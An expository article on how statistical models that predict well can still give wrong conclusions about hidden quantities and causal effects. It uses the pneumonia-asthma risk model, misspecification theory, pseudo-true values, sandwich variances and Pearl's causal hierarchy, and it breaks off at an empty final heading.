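# Wrong conclusions about hidden quantities and causes from models that predict well

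## Observed data, hidden quantities and wrong models

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, and fitting it means picking the member of the family that agrees best with some recorded data. People often use the fitted model to estimate something nobody recorded, such as the effect of a drug, a buyer's preferences, or what would have happened to a patient under different care. A model can fit the data closely and still be wrong about these things. Statisticians, economists and machine-learning researchers have all studied this problem under different names, and a medical project from the 1990s illustrates most of it.

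### Asthma and pneumonia

The project aimed to find pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which costs less than a hospital bed and is usually more comfortable. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) trained eight kinds of model on the records of 9,847 patients from American hospitals and tested them on 4,352 others, about 11% of whom had died. Each model used some or all of 46 findings, such as age, blood pressure and a history of asthma, to predict whether a patient would survive the hospital stay. The models did well. Among the roughly 30% of patients that each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

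One method in the project wrote its results as readable if-then rules. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that, on one of the pneumonia datasets, the method learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, but the project's doctors thought the rule probably reflected a true pattern, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017). They explained that people with asthma notice trouble with their breathing early and get care sooner, and that hospitals tend to admit them at once, often straight to intensive care. On this account, the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The explanation is very plausible, but it rests on clinical judgement rather than a test.

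In 2015, Caruana and colleagues used a newer type of model to reanalyze the records of 14,199 patients. The model adds up a separate curve for each finding, so a person can inspect the curves one by one. It ranked patients slightly better than logistic regression, the standard method, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843. The AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect these patterns have the same origin.

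Whether the pattern is an error depends on what the model is used for. Caruana says an insurer should keep it, because the insurer needs to know how many patients will die under the care they normally get. A doctor deciding whom to send home should not, because patients sent home lose the care that kept the death rate low. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) calls the insurer's quantity the risk "under current care" and the doctor's a prediction under intervention.

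A model can predict death rates correctly under usual care and still be wrong about what would happen under light care. Suppose, in an invented example, that 20% of asthmatic patients would die under light care and 6% under intensive care, and that 90% of them get intensive care. For other patients, suppose the death rates are 12% and 4%, and only 10% get intensive care. If chance alone decides who gets intensive care within each group, then 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 20% = 7.4% of asthmatic patients die, compared with 11.2% of the others. A model fitted to enough of these records will predict 7.4% and 11.2%, which are exactly right for patients under usual care. If everyone got light care, the death rates would be 20% and 12%.

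### Terms and notation

Here $X$ is a patient's findings, $Y$ is 1 if the patient dies, and $T$ is the care given, 1 for intensive and 0 for light. In the pneumonia data, $X$ and $Y$ were **observables**, quantities that the records contain. The 46 findings described patients on admission and did not include the care that followed.

A **latent variable** is a quantity in the model that the data never contain, so the modeller has to infer it. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) tried one in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, later work on a different set of patients. Their mixture model gives each patient a hidden class $H$ and treats the findings $f_1, \dots, f_n$ and the outcome as independent of one another within a class. The **posterior** is the probability of a hidden value given the data; here it is $P(h \mid f_1, \dots, f_n) \propto P(h)\prod_i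 P(f_i \mid h)$. The **likelihood**, $P(D \mid \theta)$, is the probability of the data under a model with parameters $\theta$, and maximum likelihood picks the $\theta$ that makes it largest. Cooper and colleagues chose the number of classes by searching for the best likelihood after a penalty for complexity. So a class is in the model because it helps to account for the records, and no step checks whether it corresponds to a real kind of patient.

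To describe causes, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) uses $Y_t$ for the outcome when somebody sets the treatment to $t$. The pneumonia models estimated $P(Y=1 \mid X)$, but the decision to send a patient home requires $P(Y_0=1 \mid X)$, the probability of death under light care. The **causal effect** of intensive care is $P(Y_1=1 \mid X) - P(Y_0=1 \mid X)$, which for the invented asthmatics is 6% − 20%, or 14 percentage points fewer deaths. A **counterfactual** concerns what would have happened in a single case under a different treatment. If a woman survived in intensive care, we observe $Y_1 = 0$ but can never observe $Y_0$, her outcome under light care.

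A **confounder** is a common cause of treatment and outcome, $T \leftarrow C \rightarrow Y$. Asthma would confound an estimate of how intensive care affects pneumonia patients, because it sends them there and also makes their pneumonia more dangerous. Van Geloven and colleagues give a real example from a heart-disease model built on data from more than 400,000 patients in New Zealand. For one woman who takes blood-pressure medication, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11%, which drops to 8% if only that entry is changed to "no medication". Past high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, probably led doctors to prescribe the medication and also raised the risk; the medication itself is very unlikely to be the cause.

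Assigning treatment by coin flip removes confounding, because the coin flip is related to the outcome only through the treatment. The average effect is then the difference in outcome rates between the two groups, $P(Y=1 \mid T=1) - P(Y=1 \mid T=0)$, as Lewbel (2018) shows in *The Identification Zoo*. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues ruled out random assignment for pneumonia patients as unethical, because it would mean sending some severely ill people home.

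A **structural model** has parts that represent the real mechanism. Here, one part would describe how doctors assign care and another what that care does, $P(Y,T \mid X) = P(T \mid X)\,P(Y \mid X,T)$, with the assumption that the second part stays the same when doctors change the first. A **reduced-form model** sums over the care given and keeps only $P(Y \mid X) = \sum_t P(t \mid X)\,P(Y \mid X,t)$. This is enough for prediction as long as doctors keep assigning care as they always have, but a tool for deciding whom to admit is meant to change how they assign it.

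### Too little data, a wrong model, or data that fit several models

In *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949), the economist Tjalling Koopmans split inference into two steps. The first is to infer the probability distribution behind the observations, and the second is to infer the structure that produced that distribution. This split helps distinguish three faults that people often confuse.

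**Overfitting** happens in the first step. A flexible model trained on few records picks up accidents of the sample, and its predictions get worse on new patients. More data of the same kind fixes this. Cooper and colleagues looked for overfitting in 1997 by training neural networks on between 100 and 6,000 cases, and found that the error rate stopped falling appreciably at about 3,000, a third of their full training set. Overfitting also doesn't explain the asthma rule well, because the pattern holds in the test patients too. Caruana notes in the lecture slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022) that a model earns high test accuracy by predicting such patterns.

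Shalizi's *Misspecification in Statistical Models* (2026) defines **misspecification** as the true distribution lying outside the family of distributions under consideration, and adds that there are very few situations where anyone should believe a model to be free of it. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt illustrates it in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* with a straight line fitted to a curve. For $y = x^2$, the best line has slope 1 if the x-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and slope 3 if they are spread evenly between 1 and 2. A million points will determine either slope to several decimal places, even though a parabola has no single slope. More data only brings the fit closer to the member of the wrong family that is nearest to the true distribution in KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

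A commenter on Steinhardt's post objected that a capable learner would notice the bend and switch to a quadratic. The objection is right for this example, because a richer family of models fixes misspecification when the misfit is visible in the observed data.

It does not solve **non-identification**, which belongs to Koopmans's second step. *Identification* (Dufour and Hsiao, 2006) defines two settings of a model as observationally equivalent when they give the same distribution of observables, $F(y,\theta_0) = F(y,\theta^*)$ for almost all $y$. A quantity is identified if it has the same value in all equivalent settings. If asthma really did protect people in the invented hospital and intensive care achieved nothing, so that 7.4% of asthmatics and 11.2% of the others died regardless of treatment, the records of findings and deaths would be the same as before. But sending the asthmatics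 home would then be harmless, whereas under the earlier assumptions it would nearly triple their deaths.

More records of findings and deaths cannot distinguish the two accounts. As Manski explains in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, collecting more observations reduces sampling error but does not solve an identification problem. Solving it requires a stronger assumption or a different kind of data. In the invented example, recording which patients went to intensive care would be enough. Under one account, the death rate of asthmatics would be 6% with intensive care and 20% without it, while under the other the two rates would be equal.

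Stronger assumptions can themselves be wrong, as one in the pneumonia project may have been. The project's hospital database had no patients treated at home, so the risk of dying at home was not identified. Cooper and colleagues (1997) explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995), a rule-learning study, lists the same assumption among its limitations. If the doctors were right about asthma, the assumption is false for asthmatics and the resulting model of home risk is misspecified. No check against inpatient records could have revealed this mistake.

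The repair that Caruana and colleagues propose must also draw on knowledge from outside the data. An expert deletes the asthma term from the model or redraws it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The expert has to use medical judgement to decide how far to raise it, because the inpatient records don't contain that figure.

A large dataset does not prevent wrong causal conclusions either. Van Geloven and colleagues discuss a model of COVID-19 deaths, fitted to the records of more than 17 million British adults, in which current smokers had a lower risk of dying than non-smokers. This is probably because the model also included respiratory disease, which smoking causes, and so hid part of the harm. Its developers had warned against interpreting the results causally, but French policy-makers at first took smoking to be protective and nearly excluded smokers from the country's shielding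 measures.

### A name does not make a latent variable real

Steinhardt is mainly concerned with models whose latent variable is itself the quantity of interest. Economists, for instance, fit models of consumer choice in which $x$ describes the buyer, $y$ is the drink the buyer chooses, and $z$ is the buyer's utility function, a numerical summary of preferences. The modeller usually first finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that best predict the recorded choices, maximising $\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ with $z$ summed out, and then infers the buyer's preferences from $p_{\hat\theta}(z \mid x, y)$. If the model is well specified, this procedure converges on the right distribution for $z$.

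Now suppose that people want cold drinks on hot days and that nobody recorded the temperature. The fitted model may attribute the taste for cold drinks to another variable correlated with the weather. It may also infer a wider distribution over $z$, or estimate more similar utilities for different drinks so that random noise can explain the switching. In each case, the model may still predict purchases well even though the inferred preferences are biased.

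Steinhardt argues that the procedure relies on a sleight of hand in the notation: "just because we call z 'the utility function' does not make it so." The first stage optimizes only the prediction of $y$, so $z$ will be whatever helps predict $y$, and it is the modeller who labels it a utility function. Buyers may not even have preferences that a utility function can represent.

He also points out that the slope of a line through a parabola has no true value, so no estimate of it can be correct. But a buyer's preferences, or a patient's chance of surviving at home, can be real even when the model is wrong, and then the estimate can be false.

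### What would count as evidence

Accuracy on held-out records of the same kind is weak evidence about a hidden quantity, since observationally equivalent models all score the same. Accuracy after deployment can be weak evidence too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a hospital that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to radiation. They now die sooner than before, which fits the model's predictions, so its AUC holds steady or improves even though its use harms patients. In the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, a model whose predicted risks match the observed death rates both before and after its introduction has changed nothing, so it was no use for decisions.

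Better evidence comes from finding out the hidden value independently, or from changing something and checking whether the model predicted the result. Steinhardt bases his criterion on the second method. He proposes that an inferred value is good if it predicts well across many different situations, including interventions. Meeting this criterion would determine every aspect of $z$ that could affect a measurement in one of those situations, which is much more than fit to a single dataset can do, though it would not prove that $z$ matches reality in every respect. Steinhardt concedes that it is unclear how to train a model to meet the criterion, since most of the situations never occur.

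In 1997, Cooper and colleagues described a feasible test of the pneumonia models. Researchers would randomise clinicians instead of patients, giving only some of them the model's advice when they decide whom to admit. If those clinicians' patients did at least as well as the others, and more of them stayed at home, the advice would probably be useful. But this trial would measure the average effect of the advice, so it could miss harm from a bad rule about a small group. To detect harm from the asthma rule, the researchers would have to compare the asthmatic patients in the two arms separately.

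## What a wrong model converges to as data accumulate

As data accumulate, a wrong model's parameter estimates usually converge to the values that bring its predictions of the recorded data closest to the truth, where the fitting method determines what counts as closest. The fitted model can still be far off about anything the data do not record, and sometimes about things they do.

### Why maximum likelihood minimises KL divergence

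Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be independent observations from a true density $p_0$, and let $p_\theta$ be the density under a model with parameters $\theta$. The likelihood is the product of the $p_\theta(x_i)$, and the $\theta$ that maximises it also maximises the average logarithm,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log p_\theta(x_i).$$

As $n$ grows, this average approaches its expected value $E_0[\log p_\theta(x)]$, by the law of large numbers. Here $E_0$ means an average over the true distribution. Adding and subtracting $E_0[\log p_0(x)]$ gives

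$$E_0[\log p_\theta(x)] = E_0[\log p_0(x)] - E_0\!\left[\log \frac{p_0(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\right].$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\theta$. The expectation in the second term is the KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta)$. Maximising the likelihood of a very large sample is therefore the same as minimising the KL divergence from the true distribution of the observables to the model's.

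The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. A well-specified model can bring it to zero. A misspecified model cannot, and its estimates go instead to the **pseudo-true value**,

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta).$$

The distribution $p_{\theta^*}$ is the **KL projection** of the true distribution onto the model. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) argues that $\theta^*$ is a legitimate target in its own right, because it is what the fitting procedure estimates.

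Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, consider a fair coin and a model that allows only four values for the chance of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The KL divergences from the truth are about 0.144, 0.087, 0.020 and 0.511, so the pseudo-true value is 0.6. Someone who fits this model to enough flips will conclude that the coin favours heads.

### What the theorems require

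The derivation has a gap, because the law of large numbers gives convergence at each $\theta$ separately, but the location of the maximum depends on all values of $\theta$ at once. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) reports that two statisticians took up the problem independently in the 1960s. In 1967, one of them, Peter Huber, gave very general conditions under which the maximum likelihood estimate converges to a well-defined limit even though the model is wrong.

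The other was Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, who studied Bayesian posteriors. He showed that, under certain conditions, nearly all the posterior probability ends up on a particular set of parameter values, which may contain more than one point. Esponda and Pouzo prove a version in which this set consists of the values that minimise the KL divergence. They assume that

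- the observations are independent and come from one distribution;
- the parameter set is closed and bounded;
- the model's densities vary continuously with $\theta$, and their ratios to the true density stay within a bound that has a finite average;
- the prior density stays above some positive number everywhere.

Then the posterior probability of any closed region that excludes the minimisers shrinks roughly like $e^{-n\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the gap between the smallest divergence inside the region and the smallest overall.

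White brought the maximum likelihood results into one framework. *One-bit Submission for Locally Private Quasi-MLE* (2022) restates his two main conditions, which he assumes in addition to some regularity of the densities. A single function with a finite average must bound $|\log p_\theta(x)|$ for every $\theta$, and $E_0[\log p_\theta(x)]$ must have a unique maximum. The data need not be independent, since White later proved a similar result for dependent data. *Non-asymptotic bounds for quasi-MLE, misspecified models, and dependence under group sequential sampling* (2026) starts from that result. White warned in his 1982 abstract that the limit "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest."

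More than one value in a wrong model can fit best. Suppose the coin is fair and the model allows only 0.25 and 0.75, which fit equally badly. If the two start with equal probability, the posterior odds of 0.75 against 0.25 are 3 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. A surplus of 100 heads is unremarkable in 10,000 flips, yet it gives odds of $3^{100}$, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$, to 1. As the flips continue, the surplus keeps returning to zero and changing sign, so the posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty of one wrong value and near-certainty of the other. The blog post *likelihood ratio model selection* (2020) calls this sort of behaviour "Berk's paradox". *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior does converge to a single point.

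### A straight line through a parabola

In Steinhardt's example of a line fitted to $y = x^2$, a short calculation gives the pseudo-true value. Suppose that $y$ equals $x^2$ plus a trace of random error, and that the model is a line with normal errors of fixed size. The log-density of each point is then a constant minus a multiple of the squared error, so the KL projection is the least-squares line. Its slope is $\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)/\mathrm{Var}(x)$. For $x$ spread evenly over $[0,1]$,

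$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,x^2) = E[x^3] - E[x]\,E[x^2] = \tfrac14 - \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13 = \tfrac1{12}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(x) = \tfrac1{12},$$

and the slope is 1. The variance of $x^2$ is $\tfrac15 - \tfrac19 = \tfrac4{45}$, so the line explains $\tfrac1{12} \div \tfrac4{45}$, or about 94%, of the variation in $y$. On $[1,2]$ the same calculation gives a slope of 3, and the line explains more than 99%.

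In general, the slope for $x$ spread evenly over $[a,b]$ is $a+b$. An analyst with data from $[-1,1]$ would get a slope of 0 and might report that $x$ has no effect, although $x$ almost completely determines $y$. So "the effect of $x$" in this model depends partly on where the analyst collected the data. The true rate of change at a point is $2x$.

Although it explains a high percentage of the variance, the line fitted on $[0,1]$ predicts about 1.8 at $x = 2$, where the right answer is 4. The problem would show up in a plot of the errors, which are positive at both ends of the range and negative in the middle, but not in the percentage of variance explained.

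### Growing certainty about the wrong number

Berk's result locates the posterior but does not describe its shape. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that it approaches a narrow normal distribution,

$$\theta \mid x_1,\dots,x_n \;\approx\; N\!\left(\hat\theta_n,\; \tfrac1n V^{-1}\right),$$

where $\hat\theta_n$ is the maximum likelihood estimate and the matrix $V$ measures how sharply the KL divergence curves upward around $\theta^*$. Their conditions for independent data are mild. The log-density must be smooth enough near $\theta^*$, the divergence must have a proper bowl-shaped minimum there, and the prior density must be continuous and positive nearby. Some moments must also be finite, and statistical tests must be able to tell $\theta^*$ from distant parameter values as the sample grows. Such tests exist if the parameter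 set is closed and bounded, the minimiser is unique and the densities vary continuously enough with $\theta$.

The posterior's width therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, however far $\theta^*$ is from the value the analyst wants. In the example of the fair coin and four allowed values, suppose the model starts with equal probabilities. If 50 of the first 100 flips are heads, the posterior odds of 0.6 against 0.3, the next most probable value, are about 800 to 1. With 500 heads in 1,000 flips, the odds are about $10^{29}$ to 1, so the posterior puts nearly all its probability on a biased coin even though exactly half the flips were heads.

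Variational Bayes is a popular way to speed up computation by replacing the exact posterior with a simpler distribution. *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* (Wang and Blei, 2019) proves that this approximation converges to the same $\theta^*$. With enough data, the error in its predictions comes almost entirely from the wrong model rather than from the approximation.

### What the sandwich variance repairs

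A misspecified model also tends to misstate its own sampling error. Let $s(x)$ be the derivative of $\log p_\theta(x)$ with respect to $\theta$, taken at $\theta^*$. Its true average is zero, because $\theta^*$ is a maximum. The estimate $\hat\theta_n$ makes the corresponding sum over the data zero, and a first-order expansion around $\theta^*$ gives

$$0 \approx \sum_{i=1}^n s(x_i) - nV(\hat\theta_n - \theta^*), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat\theta_n - \theta^* \approx V^{-1}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s(x_i).$$

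If $J$ is the true variance of $s(x)$, then the variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\frac1n\, V^{-1} J\, V^{-1}.$$

Statisticians call this the **sandwich variance** because $J$ sits between two copies of $V^{-1}$. If the model is well specified, $J$ equals $V$ and the formula reduces to the usual $V^{-1}/n$. The two matrices generally differ when the model is misspecified, which is why White found the standard tests invalid. White also used this difference to test for misspecification, since a large gap between the estimates of $J$ and $V$ is a sign that the model is wrong.

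Bayesian posteriors have the ordinary variance $V^{-1}/n$, so they have the same fault. Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate it with a model that assumes normal data with variance 1, when the true variance is $\sigma^2$. The model's interval for the mean has the right centre, but its width is $1/\sigma$ times what it should be. If $\sigma = 2$, an interval that should contain the true mean 95% of the time contains it only 67% of the time. If $\sigma = \tfrac12$, the interval is twice as wide as it should be and nearly always contains the true mean.

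Hoff and Wakefield (2018), in *Bayesian sandwich posteriors for pseudo-true parameters*, ran a simulation in which the mean of $y$ was a straight line in $x$ but the scatter around it grew with $x$. Their working model assumed constant scatter. With 500 observations, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true slope in 68% of simulated datasets, while sandwich intervals contained it in 93% or 94%. But with only 10 observations, the usual sandwich intervals contained the slope about 65% of the time, because the estimate of $J$ was poor. Treating $J$ as uncertain raised this to 87%, and adding some accurate prior information about the line raised it to 95%.

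In that simulation the model had the line right and only the scatter wrong, so a valid interval for $\theta^*$ was also valid for the quantity of interest. With the parabola, the line itself is wrong. After a million points from $[0,1]$, the ordinary 95% interval for the slope is about $1 \pm 0.0005$. This is too narrow, since intervals computed this way contain the limiting value of 1 only about 88% of the time. The sandwich interval, about $1 \pm 0.0006$, is correct for the pseudo-true slope but useless for estimating the rate of change at $x = 0.9$, which is 1.8. *The Statistical Compass* makes the same distinction for regression, noting that the sandwich can give a more accurate variance but does not settle whether the limit is the treatment effect the analyst wanted.

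False precision can also arise when a model determines only a range of parameter values. Kaido and Molinari (2024), in *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification*, warn that a wrong assumption in such a model can shrink the range or even empty it, and that readers may mistakenly take a narrow range as a sign that the data are informative. Their method targets the set of all values that minimise a version of the KL divergence. This set is never empty, and the method's confidence sets are valid for its members. Kaido and Molinari acknowledge that whether those members are of real interest is a separate question.

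### Hidden variables and the chain rule

The slope in the parabola example is at least a summary of recorded data. For a latent variable the position is worse, as Steinhardt argued, and a short derivation shows exactly why. Suppose each case has a recorded part $x$ and a real but unrecorded part $z$. Any joint density factors as $p(x,z) = p(x)\,p(z \mid x)$, so

$$\log\frac{p_0(x,z)}{p_\theta(x,z)} = \log\frac{p_0(x)}{p_\theta(x)} + \log\frac{p_0(z\mid x)}{p_\theta(z\mid x)}.$$

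Averaging both sides over the true distribution gives the **chain rule** for KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(x,z)\,\|\,p_\theta(x,z)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big) + E_0\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(z\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The left side measures how wrong the whole model is. The first term on the right measures how badly it predicts the observables, and the second measures how wrong its inferences about $z$ from $x$ are on average. Maximum likelihood on the recorded data minimises only the first term, whatever the value of the second at the resulting $\theta$.

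Better fit can even make the second term larger. In the invented hospital, 90% of asthmatic patients get intensive care, 6% die under intensive care and 20% die under light care, for an overall death rate of 7.4%. An analyst has no record of who got which care but knows the 6% figure from elsewhere. The analyst wrongly assumes that only half of the patients got intensive care, and wants to estimate $q$, the death rate under light care. The model's overall death rate is $0.5 \times 6\% + 0.5 \times q$. It matches the observed 7.4% when $q = 8.8\%$, so the maximum likelihood estimate converges to 8.8%. In this model, the true value of 20% would imply an overall death rate of 13%, far above the observed rate.

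| Light-care death rate in the model | Divergence over deaths | Average divergence over care, given deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (true) | 0.016 | 0.352 | 0.368 |
| 8.8% (best fit) | 0 | 0.374 | 0.374 |

Moving $q$ from its true value to the best-fitting one makes the predictions of deaths perfect but the model as a whole worse. The estimate of $q$ compensates for the error in the assumption about care, much as a wrong parameter in a physical model can compensate for missing physics. If the hospital had recorded the care, maximum likelihood would have minimised the total instead and given $q = 20\%$, the death rate among the patients with light care, despite the wrong assumption about how many there were.

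### When the pseudo-true value is the right answer

Many wrong models do give right answers to particular questions. The clearest cases are exponential families, a class that includes the normal, Poisson and binomial distributions. Their densities have the form

$$p_\theta(x) = h(x)\exp\Big\{\sum_j \theta_j\, g_j(x) - c(\theta)\Big\},$$

where the $g_j$ are chosen functions of the data, such as $x$ and $x^2$, and $c(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Hoff and Wakefield find the pseudo-true value by setting the derivative of $E_0[\log p_\theta(x)]$ to zero, which gives $E_0[g_j(x)] = \partial c/\partial\theta_j$. In these families $\partial c/\partial\theta_j$ is the model's own average of $g_j$. At $\theta^*$, therefore,

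$$E_{\theta^*}[g_j(x)] = E_0[g_j(x)] \quad\text{for every } j.$$

The fitted model reproduces the true averages of the $g_j$ exactly, no matter how wrong its shape is. For example, a Poisson model of hospital admissions converges to the right mean even if the counts vary much more than a Poisson distribution allows.

A wrong model can converge to the correct mean and variance and still be wrong about other quantities. Suppose waiting times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 hour, and an analyst fits a normal distribution. The fit converges to the correct mean and variance, which are both 1. But the fitted model gives a 0.13% chance of a wait longer than 4 hours, when the true figure is 1.8%, and a 16% chance of a wait of less than zero.

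A wrong model can still converge to the true mean. The mean is a feature of the distribution of the observables, so it has a true value whether or not the model is right, and the equation that fitting solves sets the model's mean equal to that value in the limit. The same is true of the least-squares slope, if the analyst wants the slope itself. It equals $\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)/\mathrm{Var}(x)$ in the population, and it gives the best straight-line predictions for new cases from the same population.

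Whether a wrong model's estimate converges to a causal effect depends on how treatments were assigned. Suppose we fit a straight line with normal errors to deaths against treatment. This model is wrong because each outcome is either 0 or 1. In a randomised trial, its slope still converges to the difference in death rates between the two groups, which is the average causal effect. If doctors choose the treatments, the slope converges to a difference in death rates that includes any confounding.

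Some agreements are closer to luck. When $x$ is spread evenly over $[a,b]$, the slope of the line fitted to the parabola equals the average of the true rate of change, $2x$. If $x$ instead follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, the slope is 4 and the average rate of change is 2. There is also no simple rule for models with hidden variation between people or hospitals. *The Statistical Compass* reports that if the modeller assumes the wrong distribution for this variation, the estimated effect may or may not remain correct.

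### A few strange observations can move the target

The pseudo-true value can also depend heavily on a tiny part of the true distribution. Park, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2025), in *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models*, consider a model that allows only two coins, one that never lands heads and one that is fair. If the real coin lands heads once in a million flips, the first coin is intuitively the better match, but the KL projection is the fair coin, because the first gives heads probability zero and so has infinite KL divergence. A thousand flips will almost always come up all tails, and maximum likelihood will then choose the coin that never lands heads, so even a large sample can give an estimate that differs from the pseudo-true value.

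Their second example uses a normal model with variance 1 and an unknown mean. Nearly all the data come from a normal distribution with mean 0, but a small fraction $\epsilon$ come from around a distant point $a$, so the projected mean is $\epsilon a$. If one observation in a million is near 10 million, the projected mean is 10. Yet a sample of 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of containing no such observation, and its average will usually be very close to 0. Estimating the 10 to within about 1 would take something like a hundred million observations.

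Park and colleagues recommend a more stable target in such cases. The Hellinger distance, for example, compares the square roots of two densities, and the projection it defines approaches the uncontaminated distribution as $\epsilon$ goes to zero. But each measure of distance defines a different target, and the choice depends on what the strange observations are. An estimate near 0 is sensible if they are typing errors, whereas an insurer needs the estimate of 10 if they are rare but genuine losses.

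## When observed data can settle hidden structure, and when they cannot

A model can match the distribution of the observables exactly, so that its KL divergence from the truth is zero, and still give a wrong causal effect. Let $U$ be a hidden standard normal variable, and suppose

$$X = U + e_X, \qquad Y = U + e_Y,$$

where $e_X$ and $e_Y$ are independent normal errors with variance 1. $X$ has no effect on $Y$. An analyst who records only $X$ and $Y$ finds that each has variance 2 and that their covariance is 1.

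The analyst fits the model "$Y$ is $0.5X$ plus noise of variance 1.5". In this model the covariance of $X$ and $Y$ is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ and the variance of $Y$ is $0.25 \times 2 + 1.5 = 2$. Variances and covariances fix a normal distribution with mean zero, so the model reproduces the joint distribution exactly. With 10,000 cases, the standard error of the slope is $\sqrt{1.5/(10{,}000 \times 2)} \approx 0.009$, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.52, even though the true effect of $X$ on $Y$ is zero.

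The slope of 0.5 is right for predicting $Y$ in a new case where someone has only observed $X$. But the model also implies that setting $X$ to 2 would raise the average of $Y$ to 1, when the average would stay at 0. The usual checks can't reveal this error, because the residuals are normal with constant spread, no other function of $X$ predicts held-out cases better, and the sandwich variance matches the ordinary one.

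Many other models fit equally well. Suppose $X$ does affect $Y$, so that $Y = bX + cU + \text{noise}$, with $X = U + e_X$ as before. This model matches the covariance if $c = 1 - 2b$, and it matches the variance of $Y$ if the noise has variance $1 + 2b - 2b^2$. That variance is positive for every $b$ between about −0.37 and 1.37, so any effect in this range is compatible with the data. If $U$ could determine $X$ completely, $b$ could be any number. By symmetry, a model in which $Y$ causes $X$ fits too.

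*Valid Inference After Causal Discovery* (Gradu, Zrnic and colleagues, 2022) explains what the analyst's interval does cover. The paper treats the large-sample limit of the regression as a projection of the true process onto the assumed causal graph, and an interval can be valid for that projection even if the graph is wrong. When several graphs are equivalent, the paper's target is a set with one value per graph. Here, the effect of $X$ on $Y$ is 0.5 under $X \to Y$ and 0 under $Y \to X$. This set happens to contain the true effect, but both graphs leave out $U$. If the true effect had been 1, with $c = -1$, the data would have looked the same and the set would not have contained it.

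### The causal hierarchy theorem

This is the normal situation, according to a theorem that Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues present in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2022). They work with structural causal models. Such a model has background variables with some probability distribution, and a function for each observable that computes it from the background variables and other observables. To represent an intervention on $X$, one replaces the function for $X$ with a constant. The model then answers questions at three layers:

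1. Seeing: how likely is $Y$ among cases where $X = x$?
2. Doing: how likely would $Y$ be if somebody set $X$ to $x$?
3. Imagining: given what happened in this case, what would have happened under a different $X$?

According to the theorem, for almost every structural causal model, the answers at one layer do not determine the answers at the next. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one. There are no exceptions between the first two layers, since for every model there is another with the same observational distribution but different effects of interventions.

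In one of their examples, treatment $X$ and recovery $Y$ behave like two independent fair coins. The two may be causally unrelated. But suppose there are two hidden fair coins, $U_1$ and $U_2$, and that under normal practice patients get the treatment exactly when the coins match. A patient recovers if $U_1 = 1$, or if $U_1 = 0$, $U_2 = 1$ and the patient is treated. Nobody with $U_1 = 0$ and $U_2 = 1$ gets the treatment under normal practice, so the records again show two independent coins. Yet treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4.

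In another of their examples, a drug that lowers overall survival looks beneficial in the records. Only people with natural resistance to the disease develop a certain symptom, and doctors give the drug mainly to patients who have it. Survival is 74% among the treated and 32% among the untreated, but it would be 25% if everyone took the drug and 40% if nobody did.

Experiments can show how an intervention changes outcomes across a population, which observed associations alone may not (the second layer), but they usually cannot show what would have happened to a particular person under a different treatment (the third). Suppose 50% of patients survive in both arms of a randomised trial, and one treated patient died. If the treatment has no effect on anyone, this patient would have died anyway. If it saves the half of patients who would otherwise die and kills the half who would otherwise live,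 the patient would have survived without it. Both accounts predict the same survival rate in each arm, so no result of the trial could distinguish them.

Bareinboim and colleagues caution that causal inference is still possible under the theorem, but answers at a layer require some knowledge from that layer or above, such as an assumption about the causal graph. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much information can be missing from observational data. In one family of models with $n$ variables, a description of fixed length can answer every observational question, but the answers about interventions require on the order of $n^2$ bits, which even infinite observational data would not supply.

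### How far the data go without assumptions

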